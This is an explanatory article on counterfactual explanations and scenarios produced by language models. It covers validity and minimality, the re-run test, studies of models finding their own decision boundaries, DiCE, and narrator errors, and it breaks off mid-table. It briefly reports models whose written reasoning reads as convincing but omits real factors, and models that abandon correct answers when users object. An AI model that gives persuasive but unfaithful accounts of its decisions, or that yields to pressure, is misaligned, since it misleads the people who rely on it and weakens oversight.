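# Counterfactual Explanations and Forecast Scenarios Written by Language Models: When They Help Decision-Makers and When They Mislead

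## What counterfactual explanations and scenarios tell a decision-maker

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a system to give a different output. For example, when a system refuses a loan application, the explanation might be "With a higher income you would have been approved." A scenario is a narrative of how the present could develop into one particular future, even an unlikely one. For instance, it might describe a year in which interest rates climb and more borrowers default.

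Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write both counterfactual explanations and scenarios on request. An applicant may take a second job because of a counterfactual explanation, and a company may hold back cash because of a scenario. Someone can check whether a counterfactual explanation is wrong by entering the changed input and seeing what the system does, but they can't test a scenario this way.

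### A loan refusal, worked through

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by subtracting half of her debt from her yearly income (both in thousands), and approves everyone who scores at least 40. One applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 10, so her score is 38 − 5 = 33 and the lender refuses her. She asks what would have changed the decision, and gets one of these answers.

| Answer | Score after the change | Decision | Verdict |
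|---|---|---|---|
| "With an income of 45" | 45 − 5 = 40 | Approved | True, and the smallest rise in income that works |
| "With an income of 41" | 41 − 5 = 36 | Refused | False |
| "With your debt paid off" | 38 − 0 = 38 | Refused | False, though it sounds right |
| "With an income of 200 and no debt" | 200 − 0 = 200 | Approved | True, but tells her little |

A counterfactual is *valid* if rerunning the system with the changed input flips the output. It is also *minimal* if it changes the input no more than the flip requires. "With an income of 45" is valid, and it is minimal if only income may change. The answer about debt is dangerous because it sounds like sensible advice but wouldn't get her the loan. This lender does penalise debt, but she could spend ten thousand clearing hers and the lender would refuse her again.

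In symbols, write $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output. The standard counterfactual is the input $x'$ closest to $x$ for which $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. The inputs at which the output changes form the *decision boundary*. For the lender, this is the line where income equals 40 plus half of debt, and the closest counterfactual lies on it.

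The "closest" counterfactual is undefined until someone chooses the distance measure $d$. If $d$ adds up the sizes of the changes in thousands, the closest counterfactual raises income by 7. If $d$ is the straight-line distance on a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other, the closest counterfactual has an income of 43.6 and a debt of 7.2. Both answers are valid under the same decision rule.

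This way of explaining automated decisions owes much to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation, and that describing the inside of a modern model to a layperson was hardly feasible anyway. They wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for next time, and they held that none of these aims depends on the model's internal logic. For finding the counterfactual they proposed a search that minimises

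$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ now returns a score and $y'$ is the score the person wants. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying far from the original input. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the score comes close enough to $y'$.

For $d$, they suggested dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread in the data, so that a change counts as small when people commonly differ by that much. If the spread among the lender's applicants is 5 for income and 20 for debt, an income of 45 is at a distance of 7/5 = 1.4. Clearing the debt and earning 40 is at a distance of 10/20 + 2/5 = 0.9, so it becomes the closer counterfactual.

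The changed input has to be possible as well as close to the original. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. When race could take any value, the search assigned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which describe nobody. When they allowed only the two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which exposed the network's bias. They also point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part. The counterfactual "With an income of 45" likewise leaves debt unchanged, although debt lowered the applicant's score by five points.

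Another limit is that a counterfactual explanation describes the system, not the world. If a lender favored applicants born in January, "you would have been approved had you been born in January" could be a correct explanation of a refusal, but it would contain no information about who repays loans.

### Why people ask "why this and not that?"

The case for counterfactuals rests partly on psychology. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely want to know just why something happened. They want to know why it happened rather than something else. He follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event that occurred the *fact* and the absent alternative the *foil*. People tend to ask when an event surprises them, and the foil is then whatever they had expected.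 The refused applicant had expected a loan. (Approval is her foil, an outcome; an income of 45 is the counterfactual, a changed cause of the outcome. The literature sometimes uses one word for both.)

The foil determines which answers are good, but people often leave it unstated. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, whose thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The applicant's question also leaves the foil unstated. If she means "why me, when my neighbour got a loan?", and the neighbour has an income of 42 and no debt, a good answer cites both differences. The answer "with an income of 45" would address a different question.

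Contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to cite the six legs, without mentioning the wings or eyes. Some philosophers doubt that all explanation works like this. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people often ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no hidden foil, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who thought that older theories of explanation could handle contrast without a special doctrine. The dispute hardly matters to a refused applicant, since she has a foil in mind. It matters more to an auditor who asks how the lender arrives at its scores in general, because he needs the rule, which no single counterfactual supplies.

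Counterfactual explanations take more effort to understand than causal ones. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared counterfactuals with causal explanations such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". A reader of the causal explanation has to picture only what happened. With a counterfactual, she must also picture what would have happened instead, which may help her reason about the decision. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that counterfactuals are not all equally helpful to human understanding. One reason may be the kind of feature they change. People who imagine how an accident could have gone otherwise seldom alter continuous quantities such as speed or time, and Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022),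 in *Features of Explainability*, found that participants understood explanations about categories (full or empty stomach) more readily than explanations about continuous amounts. Counterfactuals about income or debt, which are also continuous, may therefore be harder to understand.

Designers of counterfactual methods have mostly relied on intuition. Warren and her co-authors cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, which found that only 21% included any test with users.

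### What a language model may be explaining

A language model can write "if your income had been 45" about very different things, and a check that works for one is useless for another.

A language model may explain its own decision with a self-generated counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. When a clinician asks what would have to be different, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Checking this answer means giving the model the altered patient in a fresh conversation, because the earlier prediction could sway the new one if it were still in view. Checking whether a smaller change would also have flipped the prediction takes far more runs. The researchers used simplified data with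 two to four features and had each model judge every combination of values, which revealed its whole decision boundary. The models they tested often failed one check or the other. Even a valid counterfactual shows only how the model's prediction would change, and whether the man's heart would be any safer at 110 is a separate medical question.

A language model may be explaining another system's decision. For example, a lender's software applies the lending rule, a search finds a changed input that would reverse the decision, and a language model writes the result up as a letter. Someone then has to check both that the letter gives the input the search found and that this input does reverse the lender's decision. If the search found 45 and the letter says 41, the language model made the error when it wrote the letter. Asking it whether 41 would have been enough can't settle the question,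 because the lender's software makes the decision.

The text may instead describe a possible future. Suppose the lender's analysts put a 10% probability on defaults doubling next year and ask a language model for a scenario in which that happens. An editor can check the scenario only against the stated forecast, the known facts and its own consistency, because there is no system to rerun. She can check whether it presents a one-in-ten possibility as a near certainty, whether it starts from today's actual default rate, and whether it contradicts itself, such as by having the lender stop all new lending in March and then lose money on loans it granted in June. When there are several scenarios, planners also ask whether they differ enough to be worth reading. A scenario can pass every check and still not come true, which alone does not make it a bad scenario.

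### Convincing, faithful and useful

Any explanation can be judged on three separate properties. It is *convincing* if it sounds right to a reader, *faithful* if it accurately describes what the explained system does, and *useful* if it measurably improves the reader's prediction, understanding or decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers repeatedly conflated the first two under names such as plausibility and interpretability, often without stating which they had measured.

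"With your debt paid off" is convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes for the model's real reasoning. They consider a persuasive but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Language models can easily produce such explanations. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which the reasoning a model writes before its answer reads like a derivation but omits factors that affected the answer. Miller also observes that an explainer may want trust while the listener wants understanding, and that persuasion can then matter more to the explainer than the true cause.

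Faithful explanations can sound wrong. "Had you been white, your predicted grade would have been higher" was true of the law-school network for black students, but many readers would reject it as absurd or offensive. Readers' ratings therefore can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals for satisfaction, trust, fairness and other qualities. The examples meant to score badly on fairness included suggested changes to gender or age. For trust, the raters stated how far they believed that the suggested changes would bring about the outcome. They had no system on which to try the changes, so their answers measure how convincing the texts were. The researchers then trained language models to predict the ratings. Such a model's score estimates what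 people would find convincing, so it is even further removed from the system being explained.

The answer "with an income of 200 and no debt" is faithful but close to useless. OpenAI's model o3 gave similar answers in Mayne and colleagues' data. When asked what would raise its own prediction of a house's price above 1.5 million dollars, it named the largest house available in 46% of cases.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how a system works, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. A system highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Better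 decisions by users therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

An explanation can also be more appealing without being more useful. Warren and colleagues showed 127 volunteers the outputs of a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations ("if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5"), some saw causal ones ("because he drank 5 units"), and a control group saw only descriptions of the outcome. All then predicted the app's decisions on new cases without help. Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate predictions than descriptions alone, but not to more accurate predictions than causal explanations. People still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. The app followed a fixed formula and no language model wrote the texts, so it remains unknown how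 much fluent prose would widen this gap between appeal and usefulness.

Asking readers whether a text convinced them, or testing whether it helped them, does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The lender can check faithfulness with a line of arithmetic, but researchers have to test a language model's explanations indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be perfectly faithful and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

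Many of the indirect tests change the input and check how the output responds. These tests are also called "counterfactual", but unlike a counterfactual explanation, which is a text that someone reads, a counterfactual test is a procedure that an evaluator can apply to any kind of explanation. One version deletes the words that an explanation marks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose the lender writes only "we refused you because of your debt", with no "if" statement. An evaluator sets the debt to zero, runs the rule again and gets a score of 38, which is still a refusal. Debt lowered the score, but it doesn't explain the refusal on its own.

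## When a model writes a counterfactual about its own decision

A language model that has turned down a job applicant can rewrite the applicant's résumé into one it would have accepted. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model rated a candidate with a biology degree a poor fit for a senior software job. When the researchers asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would change its answer to yes, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They opened a new chat session, pasted in the edited résumé and repeated the original question. The answer was yes, so the counterfactual was valid.

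In the *re-run test*, the model makes a decision, writes a changed input that should flip that decision, and then judges the changed input afresh. Anyone who can send the model messages can run the test, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Why the last step needs a fresh conversation

A chat model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. After the résumé edit, the conversation contains the first refusal and a request for a version that would get a yes. If the evaluator repeats the question in the same conversation, the model may say yes because of that request rather than the résumé. That request would be absent when the model evaluates a real applicant with a computer science degree.

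The original prediction alone can bias the model while it remains in the model's context. Mayne and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) for this point.

A pass shows that the changed input flips the decision, but it doesn't show that the model has special information about itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people well in both roles. If it judges résumés as a typical recruiter would, and edits them as that recruiter would advise, the edits will work. A pass also doesn't show that the biology degree was the only obstacle, since a different edit might have worked too.

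In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, the Llama 2 and Mistral models produced consistently valid counterfactuals only when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They were unreliable on reading-comprehension questions and on judging whether one text follows from another. The Falcon models did badly on every task. Madsen and colleagues treat a failure as weaker evidence than a pass, because another wording of the request might have produced a valid counterfactual. But they consider it a serious problem if even one natural wording produces unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users won't try several. All these models are now old, but later studies also found that success depends heavily on the task.

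### Overshooting and falling short

To tell whether a counterfactual is minimal, an evaluator has to know the closest input that would have flipped the decision, and a résumé allows endless edits. Mayne and colleagues could find that input because their three tasks had few possible inputs:

| Task | What the model sees | What it predicts | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age and education | Whether the person earns over $50,000 | 1,920 |
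| House prices | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors | Whether the house costs over $1.5 million | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol | Whether the patient has heart disease | 1,936 |

The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first made a prediction for every possible input. Then, for each input, the researchers showed the model its prediction and asked it to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite. The model's prediction for the revised data was already on record, so they could look it up instead of running the model again. The test compares the model's counterfactuals only with its own predictions, so those predictions didn't have to be right about real houses or patients.

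To measure the size of a change, they used *Gower's distance*. It takes the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range, then averages over the $p$ features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

The result runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for inputs at opposite extremes on every feature. The *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus the distance of the closest input that would have flipped the prediction. An excess distance of 0 means the counterfactual is minimal.

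For example, suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million, and the closest house it places above that price differs only in having 4,500 square feet. Floor area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so it changes by 1,500/9,500 = 0.16 of its range, and the distance averaged over the four features is 0.04. If the model gives the largest house in the data as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64. That counterfactual is valid, but its excess distance is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

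Answers like this were common when the researchers asked for a counterfactual without asking for a small change. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. It named the largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise its prediction above $1.5 million, and a patient at one extreme of the data in 34% of the heart-disease cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of the counterfactuals were exactly minimal.

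The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. In the prompt, they explained Gower's distance and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. The models made changes so small that most failed to flip the prediction. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, and it fell further on the other two tasks.

| Task | Average validity, any change | Average validity, smallest change | o3's excess distance, any change | o3's excess distance, smallest change |
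|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Exact matches rose to 14.9% on average, and only about 28% of these counterfactuals were valid, so more than half of the valid ones were exactly minimal. The best result was Gemma's 31.5% on income. These results are less impressive than they sound, because a tiny change flips a prediction only when the original input is already close to the boundary, so the cases that count towards excess distance are mostly the easy ones. Excess distance also leaves out invalid counterfactuals, so it can't distinguish a change that was slightly too small from one that was far too small, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

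Falling short is the more dangerous of the two failures for a reader. A clinician who is told that the model would have predicted low risk for a patient with extremely low readings learns something true but obvious. If she is told that a slightly lower blood pressure would have been enough when it wouldn't have been, she has a false belief about the model and no reason to suspect it. Telling the refused loan applicant that an income of 41 would have been enough is the same mistake.

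More capable models weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income when asked for the smallest change, at 67%, but only 18% on house prices, where o3 was highest at 40%. The two DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, reached only about 10% on income, compared with 50% for the smaller Gemma.

The pattern also held when the researchers changed the experiment. They tried twenty wordings of each request on Llama 3.3 with the house data, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. With three other distance measures, the validity of the same model's counterfactuals still fell from 100% to about 12% when the researchers asked for the smallest change. Adding randomness to the models' answers made little difference.

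### Why the models miss

An unstable decision boundary explains few of the failures. If a model's predictions changed with every small change of wording, a counterfactual could fail by chance. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 wordings. The predictions stayed the same except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

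A minimal counterfactual lies right next to the model's decision boundary, where predictions are least stable. Even if it passes one re-run, it might fail the next, so anyone who plans to rely on it should run it several times and in more than one wording.

Another possible cause is that the models can't work out which change is smallest. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The models that reason before answering scored between 98 and 100%, and the others between 58 and 72%. Poor arithmetic may hold back the second group, but o3 got every one of these questions right and still gave mostly invalid counterfactuals. (One published example of DeepSeek's reasoning forgets to divide by the number of features, but this doesn't affect which change comes out smallest.)

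That leaves *self-prediction*, a model's ability to predict how it would answer a different question. A model needs this ability to know whether a smaller change would be enough to change its answer. The researchers read 30 examples of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. It reasoned that larger houses with more bathrooms tend to cost more, which gives the right direction for a change but not the right size.

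They then told the model to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each, and adjust the candidates accordingly. The model followed the plan but often mispredicted its own answers. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

The evidence for poor self-prediction as a cause is weaker than the evidence against the other two causes. It comes mainly from one model and one task, and the researchers judged the accuracy of the self-predictions only informally. A model's written reasoning also needn't reflect everything that affects its answer. Still, a plausible reason for poor self-prediction is that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text about the world or solving problems, but never for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. Mayne and colleagues left open whether different training could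 fix this.

### Why counterfactuals about text look better

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable verdict in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement follows from another. The researchers then had each model edit the text as little as possible to flip its own answer, and ran the model again on the edited text.

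Larger models succeeded far more often. Averaged over three ways of prompting, the smallest Llama flipped its own answer on film reviews in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate, after adjusting for task, model family and prompt. The researchers concluded that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions.

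This seems to contradict the results on houses and patients. Size alone can't explain the difference, because both studies tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and asked it for minimal changes. Llama 3.1 flipped its answer in 82% of film reviews and 87% of statement pairs under the basic prompt. The rates for its close successor, Llama 3.3, were 15% on income, 10% on house prices and 25% on heart disease.

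The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the gap. A model can make a negative film review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and almost any reader, human or machine, will change their verdict. The model can do this from general knowledge of reviews, without knowing anything about itself. The basic prompt in this study didn't ask for self-knowledge either. It told the model how "the classifier" had labelled the review, without mentioning that the model was the classifier. But the floor area at which Llama starts to predict a price above $1.5 million is specific to Llama, so Llama can't work it out from general knowledge about houses.

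The instructions also differed. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for "minimal changes", whereas Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change under an exact definition and told the models to stop just past the decision boundary. A model that follows the second instruction will fall short if it thinks the boundary is closer than it is.

The two studies also meant different things by "minimal". For text, Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original survived:

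$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The closeness score doesn't measure whether a smaller edit would have been enough, and Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. In one of their examples, a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging becomes one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Fixing only two of the three complaints might have flipped the answer. On a similar scale for tables, a counterfactual that overshoots by 0.16, as o3's did on average for income, could still score above 0.8 for closeness.

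The range of models accounts for the remaining disagreement, over whether size helps. Most of the gains in the text study came from the small end. Under the basic prompt, the Qwen models flipped their answers on film reviews at these rates:

| Parameters | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% |
| 3 billion | 22% |
| 7 billion | 65% |
| 14 billion | 81% |
| 32 billion | 92% |
| 72 billion | 94% |

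The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, which is about where this curve flattens. The average gain of 12 points per doubling covers both the steep part of the curve and the flat part, and it can't continue for a model that already succeeds 94% of the time. A high flip rate on reviews doesn't show that a model could find a boundary in a table of numbers.

### Edits that look right to people

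Kalyvas and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could improve the counterfactuals. In one version, the model first listed the words that had caused its decision and then changed only words from that list. To see whether the edits looked sensible, the researchers calculated the share of each model's edits that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer. No one read or rated the counterfactuals, so this overlap is only a rough guide to how convincing people would find them.

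The word-list prompt gave the highest overlap in 15 of the 20 model-task combinations and the greatest closeness in 15. Compared with the basic prompt, it raised overlap from 0.54 to 0.60 and closeness from 0.78 to 0.89 for the largest Qwen model on film reviews. The edits became smaller and more human-looking, but the share that flipped the model's answer fell from 94% to 83%.

The researchers concluded that this way of prompting lowers faithfulness, but their figures only partly support this. The word-list prompt beat the basic prompt on flip rate in 11 of the 20 combinations. The flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews rose from 80% to 94%. Only the three largest Qwen models did worse on both tasks. More human-looking edits may or may not be more faithful, so an evaluator has to run the model again to find out.

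The third prompt kept the model's original decision in its context while it wrote the counterfactual, and gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations. Seeing the earlier decision can help a model write a better edit, but the model still needs a fresh conversation, without that decision, to judge the result.

A counterfactual that fails the re-run test is false, but other explanations that models give of their own behavior may still have some value. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that such explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions.

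### Newer models and training for self-prediction

All the models in these re-run tests date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, including those in the 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues. Evidence about later models comes from a different kind of test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with measured rates.

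When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04 (1 would be perfect). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35. The predictions seemed to reflect how AI systems tend to behave, but not how the models differed from one another. The researchers detected no advantage for the newest and largest models over the small ones.

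These results suggest that the weakness in self-prediction persists, but they don't show how GPT-5.5 would do on the house-price task, because predicting how often one gives in to pressure is different from predicting a single answer about a house. A model that reasons at length could, in principle, keep revising the house and answering the question afresh until its answer changed. DeepSeek-R1 failed at this, but a later model might not.

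Some evidence suggests that language models have a limited ability to predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained to predict the same behaviour. This suggests that a model has some advantage in predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training can improve self-prediction, but only narrowly. The training changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

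In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got broader improvements by training models on the results of actual re-runs. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. An example like this yields a training question about whether renaming the variables would have changed the model's answer. Models trained on many such questions became substantially better at predicting the effects of changes they hadn't seen in training, including changes to prompts from a different source.

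This skill is not enough to write a good counterfactual, because the trained models answered yes or no to a change that someone else proposed, whereas a model explaining its own decision has to come up with the change itself. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also note that anyone with access to the model can try the change instead of asking about it. A developer could automate this by running each proposed counterfactual through a fresh copy of the model and showing users only those that flip the decision. The software could also search for a smaller change by trying inputs closer to the original. A user who receives the explanation in a letter and has no access to the model cannot test the counterfactual or search for a smaller change.

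## When a model puts another system's counterfactuals into words

When another system makes the decision, a language model can be used just to put that system's counterfactuals into words. In the lender's case, a search program finds the counterfactuals and a language model, here called the *narrator*, writes the letter. The search program runs the lender's software on every candidate, so the counterfactuals it keeps are valid, but the narrator can still misstate them in the letter.

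### Searching for several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant can't do, so many search programs return several. A popular one is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built by adding a term to the search that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. DiCE looks for the set of counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimises

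$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first two terms are the earlier penalties for missing the desired outcome $y$ and for straying from the original input $x$, averaged over the set. The third term is new and rewards variety. $K$ is a grid with the entry $1/(1+d(c_i, c_j))$ for each pair of counterfactuals, and its determinant is a single number that measures how different they are. For two counterfactuals it comes to

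$$\det(K) = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{1+d(c_1, c_2)}\right)^2$$

This is 0 if the two are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

The refused applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 10. As before, suppose the typical spread is 5 for income and 20 for debt. DiCE divides each change by the spread and averages over the features, so an income of 45 is at a distance of 0.7, and an income of 40 with no debt is at 0.45. Here are three pairs that the search might consider, all of them valid:

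| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from the applicant | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40 and no debt, twice | 0.45 | 0 |
| Income 45 and debt 10; income 40 and no debt | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Income 60 and debt 40; income 40 and no debt | 1.70 | 0.94 |

With no weight on diversity, the search would pick the first pair and give her the same advice twice. The second pair gives her a real choice. The third is more diverse, but one of its two counterfactuals is that she could have borrowed 30 thousand more if she had also earned 22 thousand more. Of these three pairs, DiCE would choose the third only if $\lambda_2$ were more than about 4.3 times $\lambda_1$.

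The same conflict appears in real data. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) compared DiCE with a rival method and found that where DiCE's counterfactuals were more diverse, they were often further from the original input. DiCE's sets also changed more when the input changed slightly, so two nearly identical applicants could get quite different advice.

DiCE users can limit the range of a feature or forbid any change to it, but the search doesn't account for how features depend on one another. Mothilal and colleagues warn that it could suggest a higher degree together with a lower age, and they propose filtering out such results afterwards.

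The narrator typically receives the original input, the counterfactuals, a description of the features and some instructions. It doesn't receive the lender's rule, so its input shows which changes led to approval but gives no evidence about why.

### How the prose can go wrong

Suppose the search returned the second pair, so the narrator sees these data:

| | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
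| Applicant | 38 | 10 | Refused |
| Counterfactual A | 45 | 10 | Approved |
| Counterfactual B | 40 | 0 | Approved |

Errors can enter when the narrator copies the data, shortens them, explains them or generalises from them.

| Error | What the narrator might write | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "With an income of 41, you would have been approved." | Counterfactual A has an income of 45. At 41 she scores 36. |
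| Wrong direction | "A larger debt would have helped." | Counterfactual B has a smaller debt. |
| Omitted condition | "With your debt paid off, you would have been approved." | Counterfactual B also raises her income. Without that she scores 38. |
| Invented cause | "Clearing your debt matters because debt is the main risk." | The data contain no reasons. |
| General rule from a few cases | "Applicants who earn 45 are approved." | Someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 scores 35. |

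The false advice about paying off the debt comes, in this case, from a true counterfactual that lost one of its two conditions.

The invented cause is harder to judge. The lender's rule weights a thousand of income twice as heavily as a thousand of debt, so debt is hardly the main factor. Neither the rule nor the counterfactuals can show whether people with debts are riskier borrowers.

### Attempts to make the narrator more accurate

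*Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (Fredes and Vitrià, 2024) describes an early design that split the work into steps. A classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each of 100 people predicted not to, DiCE found one, three or five counterfactuals. GPT-4o listed the likely causes of the changed prediction, then wrote a short program to count how many counterfactuals fitted each cause. Finally, it wrote advice for the person, giving more weight to causes with higher counts.

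To test the advice, Fredes and Vitrià gave it back to GPT-4o with the original record and a description of the data, but without the counterfactuals. They asked the model for a new record that the classifier would place above $50,000. GPT-4o succeeded in 72 to 93% of cases, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals, but the test involved no human readers.

The test is easier than it looks because GPT-4o has learned from its training that degrees and professional jobs go with higher pay. Fredes and Vitrià report no comparison in which GPT-4o worked without the advice. In their printed example, the new record combines a bachelor's degree, a professional job and self-employment. So many favourable changes could flip the prediction even if the advice described each of them badly.

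The advice in that example contains errors. The original record describes a married man in a blue-collar job, and one counterfactual makes him divorced and also gives him a professional job. GPT-4o drew two rules from it, that divorce can lead to a higher income with the same occupation and that a professional job leads to a higher income with the same marital status. Each rule leaves out the change that the other relies on. The counting program found one matching counterfactual for each, so both rules passed its check, and the final advice repeated the claim about divorce. The advice also said that working more hours could help, although none of the counterfactuals increased his hours and two cut them. Another counterfactual changed his gender, which none of the rules mentioned.

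Counting also encourages the model to draw general rules from a few cases. Three of the five counterfactuals gave the man more education, so the model wrote that education was the most influential factor. But DiCE starts from random values and chooses counterfactuals that are close to the original case and different from one another. Another run could have produced a set in which education changed only once.

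Later designs added a round of correction. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, had a small language model write three drafts about a single counterfactual, and a second small model merge them. They trained both models to imitate a larger one, a technique called knowledge distillation. Along with the prose, the narrator had to fill in a structured list of the changed features with their old and new values. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of narratives whose list was entirely correct. These are the results for income predictions and for predictions of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*:

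| Narrator | Income | *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
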